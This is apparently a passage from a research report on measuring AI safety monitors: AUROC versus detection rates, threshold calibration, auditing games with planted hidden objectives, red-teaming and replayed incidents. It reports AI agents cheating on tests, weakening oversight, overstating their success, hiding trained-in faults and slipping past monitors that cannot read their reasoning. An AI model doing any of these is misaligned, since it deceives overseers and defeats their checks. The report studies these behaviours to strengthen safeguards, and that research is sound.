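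Experts also disagreed about questions that matter for activation monitoring. One is whether "latent reasoning" architectures, in which a model does all its reasoning in its internal state, will replace today's text-based ones. If they do, activations could be the only record of the intermediate steps. Another is how far models will develop concepts that have no human equivalent. A probe for such a concept would be hard to train because nobody could label the examples.

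There is a reasonable case for relying more on activations. Wu and Wei's results suggest that probes become more accurate as models grow, and written reasoning has meanwhile become less informative. Probes also don't depend on what a model writes. But a probe tests for one property already named and labelled, while written reasoning can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for. Probes are also less independent of written reasoning than they appear, because researchers sometimes use readable reasoning to check them, as Cooney and colleagues did with models trained to conceal something. If that reasoning becomes unreadable, good labels will be harder to get.

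For now, the sceptics seem to have the stronger case. The Frontier Model Forum thinks interpretability could eventually match or exceed chain-of-thought monitoring, but does not think it does yet. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning, other things being equal. Taylor personally considers current oversight "pretty decent" because models that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, but thinks researchers may be working under unusually easy conditions. The May report advises developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. It also recommends that developers state which properties of a model each safety claim relies on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that the claims "do not silently expire".

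## Which numbers show that a monitor works?

The most informative numbers are a monitor's detection rate and false positive rate, measured on traffic like that in deployment, at one threshold the developer fixed before the test. Many papers instead lead with AUROC, which averages performance over every possible threshold. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every bad case at the thresholds that keep false positives low enough for its operator to handle.

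### What AUROC measures

To calculate AUROC, pair every bad case with every harmless one and count the pairs in which the bad case has the higher score. A tie counts as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½·P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one.

Suppose a test has 5 bad cases and 20 harmless ones, which makes 100 pairs of one bad case and one harmless case. Monitor A scores all 5 bad cases above 18 of the harmless cases but below the other 2. It ranks 5 × 18 = 90 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.90. Monitor B scores 4 bad cases above all 20 harmless ones, and the fifth above 10 of them. It ranks 4 × 20 + 10 = 90 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is also 0.90.

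Suppose the operator can accept false alarms on one in 20 harmless cases, or 5%. Monitor A catches nothing, because two harmless cases score higher than every bad one. Monitor B catches four of the five bad cases with no false alarms. AUROC doesn't distinguish the two monitors because it also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic.

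Real detectors can behave like monitor A. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in the internals of four fairly old, small chat models. On Llama 2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks. It caught 11% of those attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a slightly lower threshold that flagged 7.6%. On Llama 3, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on that family and caught one attack in 500.

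An operator has to pick one threshold, and the acceptable flag rate varies widely. METR estimates that its staff can cope with a false positive rate of about 5% when they check evaluation runs for cheating. Anthropic's filters for Claude block about 0.05% of production queries. A developer can also weight each kind of error instead of fixing a limit. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security questions 2, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error.

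Other single-number summaries also have problems. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares how easily monitors can follow different models. It rejects accuracy and F1 (a common blend of precision and detection rate) for this purpose, and instead multiplies the detection rate by the share of harmless cases left unflagged. That measure suits the comparison, but it would be a poor way to choose an alarm, because a monitor that catches 64% of bad cases with no false alarms gets the same score, 0.64, as one that catches 80% and flags a fifth of harmless cases.

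### High AUROC, few detections

Gao's October 2026 study, which supplied the earlier comparison of text and activation monitors, also gives the fullest account of this gap. For each of the four tasks, Gao set the thresholds on some harmless cases and tested the monitors on other cases. The thresholds were meant to ensure, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% or 10% of future harmless cases would raise an alarm. The table shows the test results for monitors that combined text with activations.

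| What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases behind the threshold | AUROC | 5% limit: detected / false alarms | 10% limit: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20% |
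| Whether an agent will fail a web task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 missed more than a third of high-stakes requests at the 5% limit on false positives. It also raised far fewer false alarms than the limit allowed, because 69 harmless cases were enough to certify only a very strict threshold. With more harmless cases, Gao could probably have lowered the threshold and caught more high-stakes requests. METR's best monitor for reward hacking had almost the same AUROC, 0.96, and caught 87% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%. The tasks are different, and METR's figure includes no safety margin for the threshold, but the AUROCs alone would have suggested that the monitors perform alike.

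More calibration data would not have helped as much on refusals. Even with a 5% threshold and no safety margin, the activation monitor caught only 75% of them, because many refusals scored no higher than the top few per cent of other requests.

The planted-instruction test gave the most extreme result. An agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict, before the agent's next step, whether the agent would obey. Gao ran each case up to ten times, and the agent obeyed at least once in 38 cases. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but it flagged none of the 38 at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit.

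This contrast is somewhat unfair. The AUROC of 0.922 compares individual attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. When Gao scored the study's main monitors by case, their AUROCs were only about 0.80. Detecting none of the 38 cases is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. But no plausible correction would make the monitor a useful alarm at that limit.

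Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can select the worse one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao retrained a probe to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Retraining for a 5% limit instead lowered detection from 72% to 57%. The results support selecting monitors by their detection rate at the intended false positive limit, but they don't yet establish a reliable way to train monitors for it. Tyagi and Heimersheim also suggest that the detection rate at 1% false positives can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly.

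### Three claims a probe result can support

The weakest of Gao's three levels of claim is that the information is present, which requires only that a probe rank new cases better than chance. A stronger claim is that activations improve prediction. For this, adding the probe to a competitive text monitor with access to the same material at the same moment must improve prediction, and the confidence interval for the improvement must exclude zero.

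The strongest claim is that a monitor's score supports an alarm policy. The developer must say what one alarm covers, such as a step or a whole task, and fix the threshold on separate data. The test must contain enough bad cases, and the monitor must keep false alarms within the limit and reach a minimum detection rate chosen in advance. Gao set that minimum at 80%.

None of the four settings met that standard. The monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals improved prediction, but neither reached 80% at both limits. Gao planned those two analyses after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks and did not set a minimum number of bad cases in advance. For planted instructions and web tasks, activations gave no clear improvement over text, so the results support only the weakest claim. The planted-instruction test had 38 bad cases instead of the required 40, and its monitor raised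 about twice as many false alarms as the 10% limit allowed.

Some of these failures matter more than others. Two extra bad cases would hardly have helped the planted-instruction monitor, whereas doubling the permitted false alarms would overwhelm a review team that had planned for 10%. The 80% minimum is a choice, and a developer who wants an extra check that takes little compute might accept 64%. The study shows that a good probe result leaves most questions about an alarm unanswered. Gao doesn't argue that activation monitors generally fail, and four hand-picked settings couldn't show that.

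### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a monitor that checks every step has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. Let p be the probability of a false alarm at one step. The probability of no alarm at that step is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, the probability of no alarm in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the probability of at least one is

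P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, this gives 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep false alarms to at most 5% of harmless tasks, an operator would need a per-step false-alarm rate of about 0.5% for ten-step tasks and about 0.05% for hundred-step tasks.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Authorised security work may look suspicious at every step, while fixing a spelling mistake never does. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on a fraction p of steps, and each task has n steps. If the alarms fall on every step of the tasks they affect, the share of tasks with a false alarm is also p. If no two alarms fall in the same task, the share is n·p. A 5% rate per step over ten steps could therefore mean false alarms on anywhere from 5% to 50% of tasks, and testing more individual steps would not narrow that range.

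A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole tasks, using the highest score from each harmless task to set the threshold. This accounts for any dependence between steps. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do something similar for single outputs in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose signal crosses a fixed threshold, and they set that threshold to control the risk over the entire output.

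Calibrating this way usually reduces detections, because the highest of many harmless scores tends to be higher than a typical one. In Gao's planted-instruction test, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% limit when each case had one attempt, but 2 of 38 when each had ten. The samples are small and the two sets of cases differ, but the results suggest that a detection rate measured on single attempts is a poor guide to how well the monitor works on a system that retries.

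### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

Suppose a developer scores m harmless cases, sets the threshold at the highest score among them, and raises an alarm only above it. Let α be the largest false positive rate the developer can accept. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of future harmless cases would score above it. That can happen only if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring share α of the harmless population. Each case misses that top group with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance of a bad threshold at or below δ, the developer needs

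(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 harmless cases. The next table gives the minimum at 95% confidence for other limits.

| Largest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
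| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

Gao's web tasks had 23, too few even for the 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly declined to count this as a false positive rate of zero. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives an example from factory inspection, where 150 images of normal products are too few to certify a 1% false alarm rate at 95% confidence, because the formula gives a 22% chance that the threshold is too low.

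A monitor tested on the minimum number of harmless cases can still miss most of the bad ones. If the threshold is set at the highest harmless score, a single unusual harmless case can raise it above most of the bad cases' scores. A larger sample lets the developer set a lower threshold with the same confidence. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

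The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent draws from the same population as future harmless traffic and the scoring does not change afterwards. These assumptions are easy to break. For example, steps from the same task are not independent cases. Gao's web test produced 2,237 scored steps, but the calibration set had only 23 independent task templates. Even when the assumptions hold, 95% confidence means that about one calibration in 20 can give a threshold that is too low.

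Coarse scores leave an operator with few thresholds to choose from. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* describes a 2026 production detector that gave 24 of 59,706 harmless samples the same maximum score, so its false positive rate could be zero or 0.04%, but nothing in between. METR found that language-model monitors asked for a score from 0 to 10 rarely used the middle values.

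### Why a threshold fails on new traffic

A threshold can miss its target by chance or because the traffic has changed. More data reduces the error from chance, but it helps with changed traffic only if it reflects the new traffic.

*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) shows how much a false positive rate can vary by chance. The researchers split the same data at random 20 times, using 200 cases to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate and 800 to check it. The actual rate averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. A developer who ran the procedure only once could have reported either extreme.

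A change in traffic can raise the false-alarm rate much more. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a rule for flagging agents' replies raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases, so its false-alarm rate on future cases from the same population would almost certainly be below about 1.6%. When the request templates and source formats changed, the rule flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of another's. Gao's planted-instruction monitor had the same problem on a smaller scale. At the 10% limit, the activation version flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases. Gao calculates that the chance of so many false alarms would be about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases were alike.

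Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this can distort a published result. They set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from a clean public collection of instructions. The detector from the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.942, then flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, depending on the model. Calibrating on the same number of real prompts lowered the rate, so the small sample was not the main cause.

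Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms close to 5%, but it also lowered that detector's average detection rate on Llama 2 across twelve attack families from 97% to 57%. Much of the apparent detection had come from a loose threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read model internals averaged above 42% detection on any model. These figures probably overstate the detectors' performance, because the attacks were public and had not been adapted to the detectors.

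Detection also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In 11 of 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% limit. Adding examples of a missed family to one detector's reference data raised detection of that family on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, the same change cut average detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%. A developer who reports an improvement against one kind of attack should therefore also report results for the other kinds.

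The signal can persist despite these failures. *SpecGuard* (2026), on detecting hidden triggers in language models, reports that clean and triggered inputs remained separated across four kinds of text, but the right threshold changed. It recommends recalibrating on representative deployment traffic rather than training a new detector for every kind of input. Developers have to repeat the calibration as users' habits change. But nobody has checked that all production traffic is harmless, so the sample may contain attacks. If the threshold is set at the highest score in the sample, one unnoticed attack could raise it above the scores of most other attacks.

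Confidence intervals show how much of a result could be due to chance. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe for detecting calls in which an agent leaks information had an AUROC of 0.82 on one model, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, a range that includes both poor and very good monitors. On another model, the probe reached 0.98 and a trained text classifier 0.96, but their intervals overlapped, so the test gives little reason to prefer the probe. An interval describes only the population tested, so readers could not have used one to foresee the jump from no alarms to 36%.

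### The figures a report should give

A reader can judge a claimed gain if the developer reports the following:

- the behaviour the monitor should catch, and whether the figures count steps, answers or whole tasks
- how the developer chose the threshold, and on which data
- the false positive rate on traffic like that in deployment, with the number of cases and a confidence interval
- the detection rate at the same threshold for each important type of bad case, again with numbers and intervals
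- the share of harmless tasks that raise at least one alarm
- the same figures for the best available alternative
- the cost of running the monitor, and what happens after a false alarm
- the versions of the model and monitor tested

AUROC is a useful addition for comparing designs before anyone has chosen a threshold.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* comes closer to reporting the numbers on this list than most publications. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user to approve each risky action. In auto mode, a classifier reviews those actions instead and blocks any that go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its own staff. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

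The false positive rate per action is fairly precise, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, though customers may use the agent differently from Anthropic's staff. If a session had 50 such actions and they were independent, 18% of harmless sessions would have at least one false alarm. Anthropic designed the system so that a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically causes one retry rather than ending the session.

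The 17% miss rate is much less certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic also used those cases to tune the classifier's first stage, which may make the 17% estimate too low. The first stage on its own reportedly missed 6.6% of them, but no whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%. The figure may be an average over repeated runs, though this can't be confirmed without the raw counts.

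Unlike the first publication, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures the obvious alternative, a person approving each action. A research firm inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 143 of the commands (14%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

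However, the study leaves out false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is not a substitute, because Anthropic has since changed the classifier. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees a block in about 10% of sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the study used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 trials are strong evidence about people's attention but much weaker evidence about the range of commands the classifier can recognise.

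Evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Together, the figures are strong evidence that auto mode catches more of the plainly dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit. They don't give a reliable detection rate for subtler oversteps, where the user's permission is ambiguous. To measure that, Anthropic would need many more real examples and would have to report misses and false alarms for the same version of the classifier.

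## How can a safeguard be tested when real failures are rare?

A developer can measure a detection rate only on cases known to be bad, and very few are known for the most serious kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised no real alert of the highest severity in tens of millions of sessions, so nobody knows what share of such cases it would catch. Developers instead plant faults in models, stage situations that tempt a model to misbehave, pay people to attack a safeguard, rerun monitors on past incidents, and read random samples of the traffic that no monitor flagged. All of these methods provide some evidence, but a perfect result is usually weaker evidence than it appears to be.

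### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a monitor catches all n bad cases in a test. The formula for calibrating a threshold on harmless cases applies here too, with the miss rate p in place of the false positive rate. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

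| Bad cases tested, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

As with harmless cases, the bad cases have to be independent. A developer can produce 3,000 transcripts by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the monitor's success depends mainly on the scenario, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than 3,000, and the limit is nearer 10% than 0.1%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of misconduct in the test, so it doesn't cover any that nobody thought to include.

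### Auditing games with planted faults

A model organism has a fault that testers know about, whereas the truth about natural faults is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out. Auditing games like the sandbagging contest use such models to test how well people and tools find faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. That is encouraging, but three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Teams also can't replay the game once they know the answer.

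Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can play any number of times. They planted 14 faults, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring one country's interests, in copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained half of the copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the fault, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had shown the fault in tests.

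Many of the resulting models revealed the planted fault when asked. The researchers then trained the models to conceal it, either by imitating evasive answers or with a method that also penalised revealing it. Using two ways to plant each of 14 faults and two ways to train concealment produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a second model write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

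The interpretability tools helped less, and their value depended on how the researchers had made the model. The table gives the average change in success rate across five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| Planting method | Concealment training | Change with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Invented documents | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
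| Demonstrations | Imitating evasive answers | Almost none |
| Demonstrations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

The best tool's overall figure also depends on the mix of models tested. The tool reached 87% on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can make an auditor less successful by producing false leads. Steering the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have. In other cases, an interpretability tool helped a lot. For one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

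Each tool's score comes from 896 runs but only 14 faults. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64. More runs would make those two rates more precise but would reveal little about a fault outside those 14. Taylor believes that auditors can usually find a hidden goal today if a designer put it there and the model is aware of it. This is more optimistic than the AuditBench figures, though a human team could combine several tools and spend much longer than the agent did.

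The benchmark also can't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a planted fault. The sandbagging game did include harmless models, and its investigators wrongly accused some of them. A better design pairs each faulty model with a control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this for five faulty models. Each control was trained on the same prompts as its faulty counterpart, but with good answers. If an auditing method flags both, it is probably detecting the extra training.

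In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) says that its audit methods had caught the planted misbehaviour in both such exercises it had run, and calls this prima facie evidence that the audit works. By the formula above, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Planting a fault usually takes a short period of training on one subject, which can leave an unnatural trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each one and through the model it came from, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens:

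δ = mean(h_after − h_before)

This difference often revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about baking. An agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying details. A fault that develops naturally during long and varied training may leave no such trace, in which case tests on model organisms would overstate how well the tools work.

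Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. Later evidence suggests this remedy is unreliable. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless faults, including a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same fault showed it about equally often. Across eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the fault clearly harder for an activation oracle to find in two and clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

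How the fault got into the model mattered much more. The oracle's answers led an investigator to the fault in 41% of cases, averaged over all the directly trained models. The figure was 11% when the researchers worked the fault into the model's ordinary post-training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was 16% for models that had learned the fault by imitating another faulty model's answers. All these models showed their faults about as often as the ones they were compared with, so the strength of the behaviour can't explain most of the difference. Even these figures come from a fairly easy setting, because the oracle could compare the faulty model with an earlier clean version.

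Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, observe that planting a fault carelessly damages a model in other ways, which leaves an auditor with less evidence. In one published collection, researchers had trained models to answer only "yes" or "no", and some no longer explained their decisions when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by direct preference optimisation, which largely restored their general abilities. In the models that recovered more, the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words, also tended to become better at revealing the hidden rule. This correlation across models doesn't prove that the damage had hidden the rule.

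Their remedy is to check that a model organism still chats, reasons and knows facts about as well as the original, and to blend the two if it does not:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_faulty

W stands for the model's weights, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller q gives a more natural model with a weaker fault. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on model organisms made in many ways, with faults of equal strength.

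Both proposals would make comparisons between tools fairer. If one tool beats another across many planting methods, it is reasonable to expect it to do better on natural faults too. But its success rate on planted faults still can't tell us what share of natural faults it would detect. Nobody knows which planting method produces faults most like natural ones, so the rate could be too high or too low.

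### Staged tests

Gray Swan, a security company, ran models through 25 staged scenarios and found cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These rates compare models, but to test a safeguard with the same scenarios, the tester must also record which cases a monitor caught.

Staged tests can produce misconduct that nobody asked for, which is better for testing a monitor than acted examples. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated without being prompted to in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) of AISI's hacking tests. This count is a lower bound because it came from a monitor, which can miss cases. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 80% of the cheating, the true rate would be about 17.6% (14.1% / 0.8). Estimating the share caught from AISI's hand-picked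 examples may give too high a figure, since people probably find the obvious cases first.

Tests that use invented situations also miss some faults. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic briefly tested how it treated simulated users with serious delusions, and the results were largely encouraging. A larger study after the release found that the model became less reliable later in long conversations, when the user kept insisting that the delusion was real. This fault arose naturally, but the first test ended too early in the conversation to reveal it. Staged tests also become weaker evidence as models get better at recognising them.

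### How hard did the testers try?

Red-teaming is the best way to find weaknesses, and the effort needed to find one is a useful measure of a safeguard's strength. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. They could still bypass every system they tested. Several hours of work might not deter an attacker, but the comparison over time is informative if the testers' skill and access stayed similar.

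The 3/n rule doesn't apply to red-teaming, because testers choose each attempt based on how the last one went. A thousand failed attempts are therefore not a thousand independent samples of what a future attacker or misbehaving agent will do. They show only that the team did not succeed with the time and access it had.

A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the strength of the test. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), working with AISI, found in November that one monitor's miss rate rose from at most 0.5% under a light test to as much as 23% under a harder one. OpenAI had previously used this monitor in production. The 95% interval for the higher figure is wide, from 11% to 37%, but all of it is far above the light test's results.

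A miss rate therefore means little unless the developer also states how strong the test was. A useful statement would include the testers' hours, skills and access, whether they could adapt to the monitor's verdicts, and how long they continued after their last success. The last item matters because Griffin and colleagues had little success for several weeks and would have reported a robust monitor if they had stopped then.

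The monitor's miss rate in deployment could be higher or lower than 23%, because the test cases were constructed and real misconduct could be easier or harder to catch. The agent in this study was also less capable than the monitor, unlike in most deployments at leading developers. Griffin and colleagues argue that a developer must explain why its test cases are informative about deployment, and they consider this an unsolved problem. The usual explanation is that the test was deliberately harder than deployment. This works well when the monitor passes, but a developer whose monitor fails can dismiss the result as unrealistic, so a very hard test may never count as evidence against the monitor. Developers could prevent this by deciding before the test which miss rate would lead them to change the monitor.

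Outside researchers have begun testing a safeguard in a released product. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 2026) describes a pilot test of the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code. In one part of the pilot, researchers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real sessions. This method places known failures in a realistic context, but they may not resemble what the agent would have done itself.

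### Replaying past incidents

A replay, such as OpenAI's of the Hugging Face break-in, uses real misconduct, so it avoids the main weakness of planted and staged cases. But there are few incidents to replay, they came from older models, and they include only misconduct that somebody noticed.

Replays can still reveal failures that invented tests did not anticipate. Griffin and colleagues describe an example that Anthropic analysed after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The researchers know of no earlier monitor test that had caught this weakness. A developer could add every such incident to a permanent test set, but should keep some out of the data used to tune the monitor.

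### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Random review of unflagged traffic is the only one of these methods that samples real misses directly, and it works well for common faults. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, AI judges read 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts from a public dataset and from internal use. In 1.9% of the public sessions, the judges found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and in 1.8%, severe cases of an agent overstating its success. At those rates, 1,000 randomly chosen sessions would contain about 19 examples of the first fault and 18 of the second. A developer could use these examples to estimate a monitor's detection rate without inventing test cases.

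When faults are rare, the review will usually find none, but the developer can still calculate how many the monitor might have missed. Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of the unflagged traffic and find no bad cases. If the monitor missed M cases, each had a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the probability that the sample contained none of them is 0.95ᴹ. This is 5.1% for M = 58 and 4.8% for M = 59. A clean review is therefore compatible with up to 58 missed cases at 95% confidence.

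This assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case they read. If they read a share q of the traffic and recognise only a share s of the bad cases in what they read, the probability of finding nothing is (1 − q·s)ᴹ. The table shows the largest number of missed cases compatible with a review that finds none.

| Share of unflagged traffic reviewed | Reviewers recognise every case | Reviewers recognise half |
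|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 597 |
| 5% | 58 | 118 |
| 20% | 13 | 28 |
| 50% | 4 | 10 |

The limits don't depend on the amount of traffic. Fifty-eight missed cases among a million sessions would be a very low rate, but if each one could cause serious damage, the number matters more than the rate. The result also gives little information about the detection rate unless the monitor has caught many cases. If it caught 100, the detection rate could be as low as 100/158, or 63%, even after a clean 5% review, and if it caught ten, the rate could be as low as 15%.

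Reading 5% of a million sessions means 50,000 reviews, or over 8,000 hours at ten minutes each. AI judges make this practical, but s is then the judge's detection rate, which must be tested separately. A developer can estimate it by mixing known bad cases into the review queue. This doesn't help if the judge and the monitor both miss a kind of failure that the known cases don't include.

Reviewers can find more failures with the same effort by reading a larger share of suspicious sessions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened. In those conversations, the models were about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's rules. Reviewers who read only these would miss faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, so they must also read some of the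 others. If they read 20% of the suspicious conversations and 5% of the others, each failure they find represents five in the first group and twenty in the second.

### A trial with and without the safeguard

A randomised trial in real use would provide stronger evidence than any of these substitutes. Randomly chosen teams or customers would get the new safeguard, while everyone would keep the existing protections. Before starting, the developer would publish what it will measure, including serious unauthorised actions, harmless work interrupted, and cost. Outside assessors would judge what happened in both groups without knowing which sessions had the safeguard.

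The assessors would need evidence of incidents from a source other than the monitor being tested. If the developer counted incidents by the monitor's alarms, the group without it would appear to have none. Assigning the monitor to whole teams is also better than assigning it to single sessions, because one person's sessions resemble each other and users may change how they work after an alarm.

No developer appears to have published such a trial. AuditBench and the natural language autoencoder benchmark compare auditing with and without a tool, but they use planted faults in a laboratory. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval used real sessions but did not randomly assign users to a mode.

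Developers who think it is wrong to withhold a safeguard they believe in could introduce it to teams in stages, in random order. Every team would get it within a few weeks, and the teams still waiting would serve as the comparison. New monitors often reach users gradually anyway, so randomizing the order would add little delay.

The size of the trial depends on how common the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

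n = 7.85·[ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

sessions, and more if sessions from the same team are alike. Take the 1.9% of coding sessions in which an agent seriously weakened oversight. A trial could detect a safeguard that halved this rate with about 2,400 sessions in each group, which a medium-sized company could collect. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, each group would need about 4.7 million. OpenAI's coding agents produced tens of millions of sessions in five months, so the traffic exists, but someone would have to establish what happened in nearly all of them.

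## How much weight do these results carry in safety cases and release decisions?

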